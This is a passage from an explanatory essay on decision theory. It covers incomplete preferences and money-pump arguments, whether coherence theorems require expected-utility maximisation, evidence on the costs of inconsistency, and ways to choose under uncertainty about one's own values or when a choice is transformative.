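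Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Sylvia prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, consistency would require her to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

The obvious reply is that Sylvia may have a ranking and not know what it is. If she can't tell which of two things she prefers, making one of them a dollar better won't help her find out. The argument alone can't rule this out, but it is more convincing if she has thought about both things for months and has nothing left to learn about either. Gustafsson counts a comparison as missing only in cases like that. On his view, completeness requires only that people would arrive at a ranking if they made the comparison, even if they haven't made it yet, much as a calculator can add numbers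 it has never been given.

The philosopher Ruth Chang draws a different conclusion from small improvements. She writes about which things are better rather than which things people prefer, but the reasoning carries over. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the greater artist, and a slightly more gifted Michelangelo still wouldn't be greater than Mozart, so the two aren't equals. But Chang argues that they can be compared. Mozart was clearly greater than some very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a chain of sculptors from that one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She thinks that if Mozart can be compared with one sculptor in the chain, he can also be compared with the next, because the improvement is so small. So he can be compared with Michelangelo too, and Chang calls the two "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

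The chain is the weak point in Chang's argument, because similar reasoning would imply that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald. Even if Chang is right that two options can be on a par, preferences between them are still incomplete as decision theorists define the term. A utility function gives one option a higher number or gives both the same number, and neither represents parity.

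### Pumping someone who can't decide

In 1997, Chang suggested a pump for people like Sylvia. Sylvia owns the egg, and a trader offers her the album for it. She has no preference between the two, so she might agree. He then offers to take the album and return the egg, which now has a small scratch. She has no preference between the album and a scratched egg either, so she might agree again. She ends up with a scratched egg when she could have kept an undamaged one.

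Sylvia's preferences don't require her to accept either trade, though, and the trader may end up trading an album for an egg. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that relies on her caution. The trader makes up to four offers, one at a time, and stops when Sylvia accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg.

| Offer | What Sylvia has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 to end the dealings | The egg, less $1 |
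| Pay $2 to end the dealings | The egg, less $2 |
| Swap the egg for the album | The album |
| Swap the egg for the album with a page torn | The torn album |

None of these small losses is enough to give her a preference between the egg and the album, so she could accept or refuse the torn album. That makes it risky to refuse the intact one, because she might end up with the torn album and can't end up with anything she prefers to the intact one. She would therefore accept the intact album if the dealings got that far. If she paid $2, she would have to choose between the egg, less $2, and the album, and she could choose either. So she pays $1 now, because if she refuses, she might end up paying $2 and can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg less $1.

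Thornley answers with a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Sylvia can't take the torn album if she has refused the intact one, and she can't pay $2 if she has refused to pay $1. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the intact egg or the intact album, so she has no reason to pay.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes a person act against a preference, provided she knows all the offers in advance, reasons backwards from them, and has transitive preferences. Suppose the rule did make her do so. She has turned down A, the rule excludes B because she likes it less than A, and she is left with C although she prefers B to C. Because her preferences are transitive, she also likes C less than A. But then she would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and she would have kept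 A.

The rule has drawbacks, because anyone who follows it has to remember what she has turned down and give up the principle that only the options still open to her should matter. Suppose Sylvia and her sister have identical preferences and both now have to choose between the egg and a torn album. Sylvia once refused the intact album, so she has to keep the egg, while her sister, who never saw it, may choose either. Gustafsson objects to this dependence on the past. The intact album is no longer available, so he doesn't see why it would be irrational for Sylvia to take the torn one.

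The rule can also fail when something unexpected happens. Sylvia might swap the egg for the album and then lose the album in a fire. If her insurer offers her either a scratched egg or a cheap vase, and she likes both less than the egg she gave up, the rule excludes both and she needs an exception.

These drawbacks seem minor. When Sylvia has no preference between her options, she has to choose in some other way, and she gives up nothing she wants by relying on her past choices. The rule helps Irene much less. Having refused box 2, she would also have to refuse box 3, because she likes it less than box 2, even though she prefers it to the box she has. Money pumps are therefore a much better argument against circular preferences than against incomplete ones.

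### What do the theorems assume?

Yudkowsky's and Thornley's essays are mainly about how advanced AI systems would behave, but the mathematics applies equally to people. Yudkowsky argues that a large family of "coherence theorems" each show, roughly, that if an agent doesn't defeat its own purposes in some particular way, its choices must appear to have a particular kind of consistency. He concludes that expected utility is the obvious framework for checking one's own decisions, since no rival has as many theorems supporting it.

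His best example is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with less money. To avoid such waste, he has to choose as if he put roughly the same dollar value on every life, even if he never thinks of a figure.

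Thornley objects that no theorem proves the common claim that anyone who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the person cares about and worse in no way. The table lists the results that writers usually cite for the claim.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
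| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries with known odds are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | The person can be described as maximising expected utility |
| Savage | Preferences among acts meet a longer list of conditions, including completeness and transitivity | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences among propositions meet a similar list | The person can be described as maximising a form of expected utility |
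| Dutch book, for beliefs | The person accepts any bet that her degrees of belief make fair | Some set of bets guarantees her a loss if and only if those degrees break the laws of probability |
| Dutch book, for learning | The same, with bets placed before and after she learns something | The same, if and only if she departs from the standard rule for updating probabilities |
| Cox | Degrees of belief meet certain conditions | They behave like probabilities |
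| Complete class | Preferences among actions in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey, and Cox show only that people who meet certain conditions can be described in a certain way. They don't involve losses, but the Dutch book results do. For example, suppose a woman thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers her 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple. By her reckoning the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts, and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. But the fault is in her beliefs, and a Dutch book doesn't show that she must have complete preferences about anything.

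The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs, and he names it as the real argument. It connects expected utility with avoiding dominated choices. But as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it can't be a reason for someone like Sylvia to complete her preferences.

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments don't fill the gap, because they depend on contestable principles, such as the principle that past options don't matter, and aren't theorems about what every agent must do. His arguments for the conditions other than completeness also rely on completeness. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his own demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and says they aren't proofs.

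Part of the dispute is over what counts as a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also applies the term to results that start from consistent choices or beliefs and map them onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would qualify under that definition, but it still assumes completeness.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. Suppose Robert cares about both children and pensioners but has no view about how to weigh them. This year he saves two children instead of eight pensioners. Next year he saves four pensioners instead of two children. If he had chosen the other way both times, he would have saved just as many children and four more pensioners. To avoid this he has to keep to roughly one rate of exchange, or at least not reverse an earlier trade on worse terms. So a person who wants to avoid waste may come to act as if he had settled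 weights. That doesn't show that he had them at the start, or that the rate he started with was the right one.

### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

Real traders could in principle exploit the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Ben chose the safe bet over the long shot, but priced the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If he is also willing to buy at those prices, a trader can sell him the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.50, leaving him with no bet and $1.50 less than he started with.

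Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that inconsistent preferences harm people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, none of which showed anyone being continually exploited through circular choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether the inconsistency harmed people.

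In those four, people mostly learned quickly to avoid reversals. One experiment began with a reversal rate of 33%, which halved after three rounds of arbitrage and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, all but two of the 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. The exception was a 1985 experiment in which arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less common.

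Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke a law of probability, but nobody tested whether they would have kept placing such bets after losing money.

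This is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find costs doesn't show that there are none, and most of the articles they counted weren't designed to detect any. People also need quick, visible losses to learn from. Ben would learn something from losing $1.50 to a trader three times in ten minutes that he wouldn't learn from one bad mortgage.

Researchers have also looked for a statistical link between consistency and success, with conflicting results. In the Dutch panel that Choi and colleagues studied, people with higher consistency scores had more household wealth, though not because anyone had exploited the others' inconsistencies to take their money. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum calculated how much money a trader could extract by exploiting inconsistencies in American households' food shopping. They found many inconsistencies,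 most of them minor.

Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson that is strong evidence against the idea that consistency pays. More than 800 people answered 72 questions about money, and those whose choices violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those whose choices didn't. But a cautious person who always takes the safe option will earn less on average and may be getting exactly what she wants, and it is hard to be sure that the study's controls for attitudes to risk removed this effect.

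Beliefs can also be consistent and wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is perfectly consistent. Researchers have estimated that about 330,000 people died because the South African government held a similar belief. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) reports a survey of 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. It checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and how close they came to the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues suggest that consistency may matter relatively little in serious decisions that reward accuracy, though their survey is small and concerns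 beliefs, not preferences.

### Why be consistent?

Gustafsson could accept all of these findings, because his argument doesn't require circular preferences to be likely to do harm. He thinks Irene's rationality can't depend on which traders she happens to meet, so if her preferences would make her pay for nothing in some possible situation, they are already irrational. Someone who shares that view has a reason to give up their own circular preferences, even if those preferences never cost them any money. The strength of that reason depends on the principles behind it, including the one about ignoring the past.

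Someone who cares only about avoiding losses should weigh how large they are likely to be against the effort of preventing them. Comparing every pair among 50 possible holidays takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons, which is far too much work to avoid a slight inconsistency. Robert, however, makes many similar decisions with other people's lives at stake, and he can review a list of costs per life in an afternoon.

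Whether people want to be consistent is a separate question. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wanted to be, but most of the students who violated the independence axiom in Slovic and Tversky's experiment kept their answers. A judge may want to treat like cases alike because it is fair, without considering how inconsistency would harm her.

Other people find certain kinds of consistency repellent. When researchers described Robert's transplant dilemma in an experiment published in 2000, most participants were angry with him for even considering the money. They are free to feel that way, but if Robert shares their reluctance and refuses to compare the transplant with anything else, patients may die whom he could have saved. The consistency of his values therefore matters to other people as well as to him.

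People can also lose something by becoming consistent. Irene could break her circle by deciding that the blue balls don't matter, and she would hardly miss them. A man torn between looking after his father and doing the work he loves could also make his preferences consistent by ceasing to care about one of them, but he would lose far more than any trader was likely to take from him.

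## How should people choose when unsure of their values, or when a choice will change them?

Suppose Samir has to choose between a job abroad and a less interesting job near his father. He knows what each would involve, down to the hours and the number of visits home, but he doesn't know how much his work matters to him compared with being close to his father. This is value uncertainty, which means being unsure what one values rather than what will happen. Learning more about the jobs won't remove it, but Samir doesn't have to stop caring about his work or his father to decide.

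### Weighting values by their probability

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) study a similar problem, in which someone doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Their basic rule is to score each option under each theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and choose the option with the highest total. Samir can do the same with the sets of values he might have. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that he cares more about his work and a 30% chance that he cares more about his father.

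| Option | Score if work matters more (70%) | Score if his father matters more (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Job near his father | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |

The job abroad wins narrowly. Samir could have reached the same answer by acting on whichever set of values he thinks likelier, but that method doesn't account for how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks there is a 50% chance that chimpanzee welfare matters. Her first option is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is the reverse, and her third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan can be certain that one of the other two is better.

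If Samir acts on his most likely values, his choice also depends on how finely he divides them. If he notices that caring about work could mean caring about the craft, the recognition or the money, and finds these equally likely, each gets about 23%. His father then ranks first at 30%, though Samir has learned nothing in his father's favour. Splitting values this way doesn't change the weighted total.

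People can assign probabilities to settled facts about themselves, just as they sensibly do with other settled facts they don't know. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7, even though the digit couldn't have been anything else.

### Putting different values on one scale

Suppose we double both scores in the column for Samir's father. The job near him now totals 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 16 = 9, while the job abroad still totals 7, so the answer has changed. Yet the doubled scores represent the same preferences, because a utility function's unit is arbitrary. The choice of unit doesn't matter while Samir uses only one function. But the weighted total adds numbers from two functions, so it needs an exchange rate between their units, and neither set of values determines one.

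Samir's choices also can't show how much he wants one job over another compared with what he would have wanted if he had been a different sort of person. If work matters more to him, his choices show only how much he wants one job over another by the standards of someone who puts work first.

If we compare two sets of values by using something both treat alike as a common unit, the exchange rate between them can depend on the case we choose. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two moral views. Utilitarians count every extra year of good life equally. Prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less, for example by counting the square root of each person's years. Both agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so saving one person looks like a common unit. If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain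 is √25 − √16 = 1. If it gives them to a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. Setting the two gains equal in each case makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 17 for the 64-year-old.

Samir might do better to use something unrelated to his dilemma, such as a week's holiday. But he would have to assume that the holiday matters equally to him whichever set of values he has, and he might not care much about it if he longs to be with his father.

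The choice of unit can greatly affect which option comes out ahead. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered someone unsure whether to rank populations by total or average welfare, and treated one unit of total welfare as equal to one unit of average welfare. Weighting each view by the person's confidence in it then favours growing the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average is what counts.

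### Giving each set of values an equal say

If no fact settles how to weigh one moral theory's values against another's, people could at least choose a method that favours neither. Ted Lockhart proposed giving the best option the same score under every theory, and likewise the worst. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into "fine" and "forbidden". They imagine a woman who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. If she applies Lockhart's idea to all the options she could ever face, one lie counts as heavily as the worst outcome on the utilitarian scale, forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, so she can't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

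MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average:

normalised score = (score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Doubling a theory's scale doubles both its scores and their standard deviation, so dividing one by the other gives the same result as before. Proponents argue that this gives each theory equal influence, because a theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being all the same.

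With only two options, the better one always gets a normalised score of 1 and the worse one gets −1. The job abroad therefore totals 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the job near Samir's father totals −0.4. So in any choice between two options, the method picks the one that the likelier values favour, and the stakes again make no difference.

With three options, the method can also behave strangely, because adding an option that someone would never choose can change which of the other two ranks higher. Suppose a recruiter offers Samir a tedious job three hours from his father, which scores 0 if work matters more and 4 if his father does. It is worse than the nearby job on both counts, so he won't take it. But adding it doubles the spread of the work scores, so the job abroad's lead on that scale counts for less. It also narrows the spread of the scores for his father, so the nearby job's lead there counts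 for more. The nearby job now beats the job abroad by 0.48 to 0.43, which changes Samir's decision.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method has this flaw and say they aren't sure how serious it is. Samir could avoid it by calculating the spread over every conceivable option, not just the ones he has, but nobody could do that calculation. They do fix a related problem, in which counting one option as two changes the answer. If Samir lists "go abroad in May" and "go abroad in June" separately, they give each half the weight in the average and the variance. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) argues that people can reasonably compare theories in several ways, so practical advice doesn't follow directly from being uncertain.

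### A parliament of values

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described another approach that he was developing with Toby Ord. Samir imagines a parliament in which each set of values has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The 70 delegates for work could outvote the 30 for his father. But if the vote isn't certain to go their way, or other decisions are coming up, they have a reason to trade. For instance, the delegates for his father might accept the job abroad if Samir agreed to spend every summer at home.

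The delegates don't need a common scale, because each one only has to decide which issues matter most by its own values. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the idea precise with John Nash's theory of bargaining. In their version, roughly, Samir chooses the option with the highest value of

(gain if work matters more)^0.7 × (gain if his father matters more)^0.3

where he measures each gain from what will happen if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose that would leave him in his present job, which scores 0 on both counts. The job abroad then gets 10^0.7 × 0^0.3 = 0, because it offers nothing if his father matters more. The nearby job gets 6^0.7 × 8^0.3, or about 6.5. Doubling the scores for his father multiplies every result by the same amount, so the nearby job still wins.

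But the result depends on the starting point. If Samir's present job is even further away and scores 5 for work and −5 for his father, the gains from the job abroad are 5 and 5, and those from the nearby job are 1 and 13. The job abroad now scores higher, by 5 to about 2.2. The starting point matters in real negotiations because someone who can walk away has more power. But neither side of Samir can walk away, so it is less clear why the starting point should help determine what he has most reason to do.

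### When there is nothing to find out

All of these methods assume that Samir has one set of values or the other and doesn't know which. But his values may be indeterminate, just as there is no fact about whether Hamlet was left-handed, because Shakespeare's play doesn't settle it. It would be a mistake to put the probability that Hamlet was left-handed at 10% because about 10% of people are. Likewise, if nothing about Samir settles whether his work matters more to him than his father, there is no fact to which he can assign a 70% probability.

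He may also know that he cares about both, in which case his values conflict but he isn't uncertain about them. He could still multiply one side by 0.7 and the other by 0.3, but these numbers would be weights for how much each side counts, not probabilities. He should revise a probability when he gets new evidence about what he values, but he would have to justify the weights in some other way, for example on the grounds that he can live with them.

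Samir could test whether his 70% is a real estimate by asking what would change it. If he can say that missing his father badly during a month abroad would lower it, he is probably estimating something. If nothing comes to mind, he has probably just picked a number. Even then, he can turn down the tedious job three hours away, because it is worse than the nearby one whichever side counts for more.

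### Keeping options open

If there is something to find out, Samir may do better to find it out before he decides. Suppose Joanna inherits a farm and can either sell it or sign a contract to run it for thirty years. She can't reverse either decision. Selling is worth 10 to her if she values her independence most and 0 if she values her family's connection to the land. Running the farm is worth 0 and 10. She thinks the two sets of values are equally likely, so committing now to either option is worth

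0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

She could instead rent out the farm for a year, which would lose her 1 point. If she learns during that year which values are hers, she can then choose correctly, so waiting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The extra 4 points, which economists call an option value, come from keeping both options open until she knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar case in 1974, in which a government can develop a piece of wilderness now or wait to learn how much people value it. They showed that the chance to learn is a reason to hold back from irreversible development, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

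Waiting a year can be worthwhile for Joanna even if it might not lead her to the right choice. If it does so with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 1, which is more than 5 whenever q is above 60%. She also doesn't need to know exactly how the two scales compare. If the delay loses a tenth of what is at stake under each set of values, and the year does lead her to the right choice, waiting is better unless one scale counts for more than nine times as much as the other. So the problem of comparing scales can easily reverse a choice between two options, but it often matters much less to the choice between deciding now and learning more.

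Joanna learns nothing by waiting if her values are indeterminate, or if she could discover them only by doing one of the things she is putting off. Waiting is also pointless if nothing she might learn would change her decision. In all these cases, she loses the 1 point and then faces the same choice, so waiting is worth 4 instead of 5. To avoid this, she could ask in advance what she expects to notice during the year and what she would do about it. She might learn more by working on the farm for a season than by renting it out while she thinks.

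Keeping options open can also make people less happy with what they choose. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported an experiment in which photography students could keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could still swap their print later liked it less than those whose choice was final, and people didn't expect the difference. This is one experiment on a minor choice, but if Joanna spends a year without settling into either life, she may learn little about how she would feel in one she couldn't leave.

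The year could also change Joanna's values. If she spends it in a city and comes to love her independence, she may have acquired a new value rather than discovered one she already had, and a different year would have given her different ones.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't fit the standard theory. Her main example is having a first child. Suppose Elena is deciding whether to have one. To apply the theory, she has to estimate how good each outcome would be for her, and many people try to do this by imagining what being a parent would be like. But Paul argues that Elena can't know this until she has a child, much as someone who has always lived in a black-and-white room can't know what it is like to see red. Elena therefore can't make the estimate the theory requires.

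Having a child would probably also change what Elena cares about. Even if she could foresee her life as a parent in detail, she would have to decide whether to judge it by the values she has now or by the ones she would have then. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become.

Critics reply that Elena doesn't need to know what an experience is like to know something about how good it would be. Nobody has to undergo surgery without anaesthetic to know it would be terrible. If parents who resemble her give her reason to think there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth 3, its expected value is

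0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

She can compare this with a life without children, which she expects to be worth 5. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that people can learn from others' testimony whether a transformative experience would be good for them.

Paul replies that someone who decides such a personal matter from data about other people is setting aside her own view of her life. That is a loss if Elena wanted to choose by imagining her future from the inside, but it doesn't show that she can't choose rationally. People also have children for reasons other than what it will be like for them, such as wanting to raise someone who will have a good life.

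The critics' reply is a weaker answer to Paul's point about changing values. Parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by values their children helped to form. Harman herself pointed out in 2009 that such gladness can be a poor guide. A teenage girl who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it. She may still have decided badly, because she could have waited and had a better life with a different child, whom she would have loved as much.

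### Choosing for past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of choosing for a group whose members disagree. The members are the same person at different times. He proposes that Elena take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each option:

value = a × past self's utility + b × present self's utility + c × future self's utility

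The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The future self who judges an option is the one Elena would become by choosing it, so her future self as a parent judges having children, and her future self without children judges not having them.

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Don't have a child | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If Elena gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.4 and her future self 0.5, having a child scores 6.4 and not having one scores 6.1. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, not having a child scores higher, at 6.2 to 5.3.

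Pettigrew's method makes clear what the decision depends on, but it leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. Since Elena chooses them now, her present self has a power that the others lack. The comparison problem also returns, because a 9 from her future self and a 6 from her present self may be on different scales. Any substantial weight on future selves also gives people a reason to become easier to please. Suppose a pill would make Elena perfectly content to count blades of grass. Her future self would give that life a 10, which could outweigh the horror she feels about it now.

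Giving weight to past selves may seem even stranger. A woman who longed at eight to be a ballerina has no reason at forty to take up ballet for that child's sake. Pettigrew argues for it partly because people benefit from sacrifices their past selves made, and may owe them something in return. A woman whose younger self saved for years to buy a house by the sea might hesitate before spending the money on a car.

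In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) offers a way to tell when past values still count. He describes Ms. Bell, who has dementia and happily gives family heirlooms to neighbours, though keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Some philosophers think her interests depend only on what she can care about now. Others think her old values can matter, but only once she can no longer care about or value anything.

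On Franklin-Hall's view, a former value still counts if the person can no longer understand what she valued and why, because she has lost the value without reconsidering it. If Ms. Bell can't reflect on why the heirlooms mattered, her interests still depend partly on her last real judgement about them, as well as on the joy she takes in giving them away. But if a healthy woman thinks about her heirlooms and decides that they are clutter, she has revised her view, and her former value no longer counts. By this standard, Elena should give no weight to the values she has reconsidered and rejected, though she may still owe her past self something for its sacrifices.

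Franklin-Hall's test is plausible, but people often lose values without having dementia or deciding to give them up. Someone can drift away from music over ten busy years and never ask whether it still matters. She hasn't revised the value, but she can still reflect on it. She may be able to find out whether music still matters to her by going to a few concerts and seeing whether she misses what she used to feel.

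### Working towards values one doesn't have

Paul and Pettigrew mostly treat a change in values as something that follows a decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values slowly and on purpose. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't yet enjoy classical music, but she thinks it has something worth loving and wants to become someone who loves it. She promises herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony, an incentive she wouldn't need if she already valued the music fully.

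Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she doesn't fully grasp. The student knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to understand better ones later. According to Callard, an existing desire, such as a wish to seem cultured, can't fully explain what the student is doing. A student who only wanted to impress people would stop once she could talk convincingly about Mahler, but Callard's student would feel she had missed the point if she stopped there.

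People often change gradually like this, which we miss if we think only of a single big decision. Elena, for example, may have spent years looking after her nieces, partly to see whether she could come to want a child. Gradual change also lets people stop partway. If the student still hates symphonies after a year, she has lost little and learned something about herself.

But Callard's account makes it hard to explain why the student is justified before she succeeds. If her reason depends on a value she will grasp only later, a recruit to a cult can claim the same kind of reason. He, too, finds the meetings dull at first, suspects he is missing something profound, and expects to understand once he has changed. Callard can reply, perhaps rightly, that classical music is valuable and the cult's teachings aren't, but neither the student nor the recruit can check this beforehand, and each will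 probably approve of the result.

They can still look for differences that don't depend on the new values. The student can talk to people who studied music and gave it up, and nobody will punish her for leaving. A cult usually tries to keep its members away from people who have left, and to punish those who leave. These freedoms don't prove that the music is worth loving, but they give her a better chance of noticing if she has made a mistake.

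### What happened when people tossed a coin

Someone who can't tell which life she would prefer might look at how things turned out for people who faced the same choice, but those who change their lives differ from those who don't. People who leave their jobs may have had worse jobs, or more confidence, than those who stay, and either could affect how happy they are later. The economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by having a coin toss determine the recommendation.

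*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) is based on a website that Levitt set up in 2013 for people struggling with a decision. Visitors described their dilemma, and a virtual coin told them to make a change or leave things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

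Many people followed the coin. For decisions that outside raters considered important, people whose coin toss came up for change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. For less important decisions, such as going on a diet, the difference at two months was 36 points.

Levitt estimated the effect of a change on happiness by dividing the coin's effect on happiness by its effect on behaviour. For important decisions at six months, his figures imply that people whom the coin told to change were about 0.24 points happier on average. If that difference came entirely from the 11% or so who changed because of the coin, each of them gained about

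0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points.

People rated their happiness from 1 to 10, according to Levitt's (2016) working paper of the same title. The seven-point scale sometimes mentioned in the published article must be an error, because the average answer at six months was above 7. A gain of 2.15 points is very large, but the estimate at two months was only 0.55 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Less important changes had no clear effect on happiness at either time.

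Levitt argues that if people were truly undecided, those who changed and those who didn't should have ended up equally happy on average. He concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the article, quotes him advising anyone who can't decide to "choose the action that represents a change, rather than continuing the status quo".

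The evidence is too weak for such a general rule. Levitt acknowledges that his participants were unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, most knew his popular books or podcast, and all were willing to let a coin advise them. Many never answered the later surveys. Using reports from participants' friends, Levitt found that those who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. He estimates that this could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at six months. It would have biased the happiness results more seriously if people who were told to change and were happy had been especially likely to reply, but he found no sign of this.

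Dividing by the coin's effect on behaviour also makes the estimates unstable when that effect is small. At two months, the coin had almost no effect on whether people moved house, and the calculation gave a gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale. At six months, the coin made only a 7-percentage-point difference to whether people quit a job, and the estimated gain of 5.2 points has a very wide margin of error. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If some people felt trapped because the coin toss came out in favour of staying in a bad relationship, leaving would look better than it was.

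Even if the results are right, happiness isn't all that people value. A father who leaves an unhappy marriage may be happier six months later and still have been right to hesitate, because he also cared about what the separation would do to his children. He could have expected to be happier if he left and still have been evenly torn overall.

The study is almost no help to Elena. The estimated effect of having a child was −0.45 points at six months, with a margin of error from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. Hardly anyone who decided to have a child because of the coin could have had one by then, so the answers mostly came from people who were still trying or expecting. The short follow-up is less of a problem for Samir. In six months he could learn that a new job is better than his old one, but not whether he will regret, ten years later, having been abroad while his father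 grew old.
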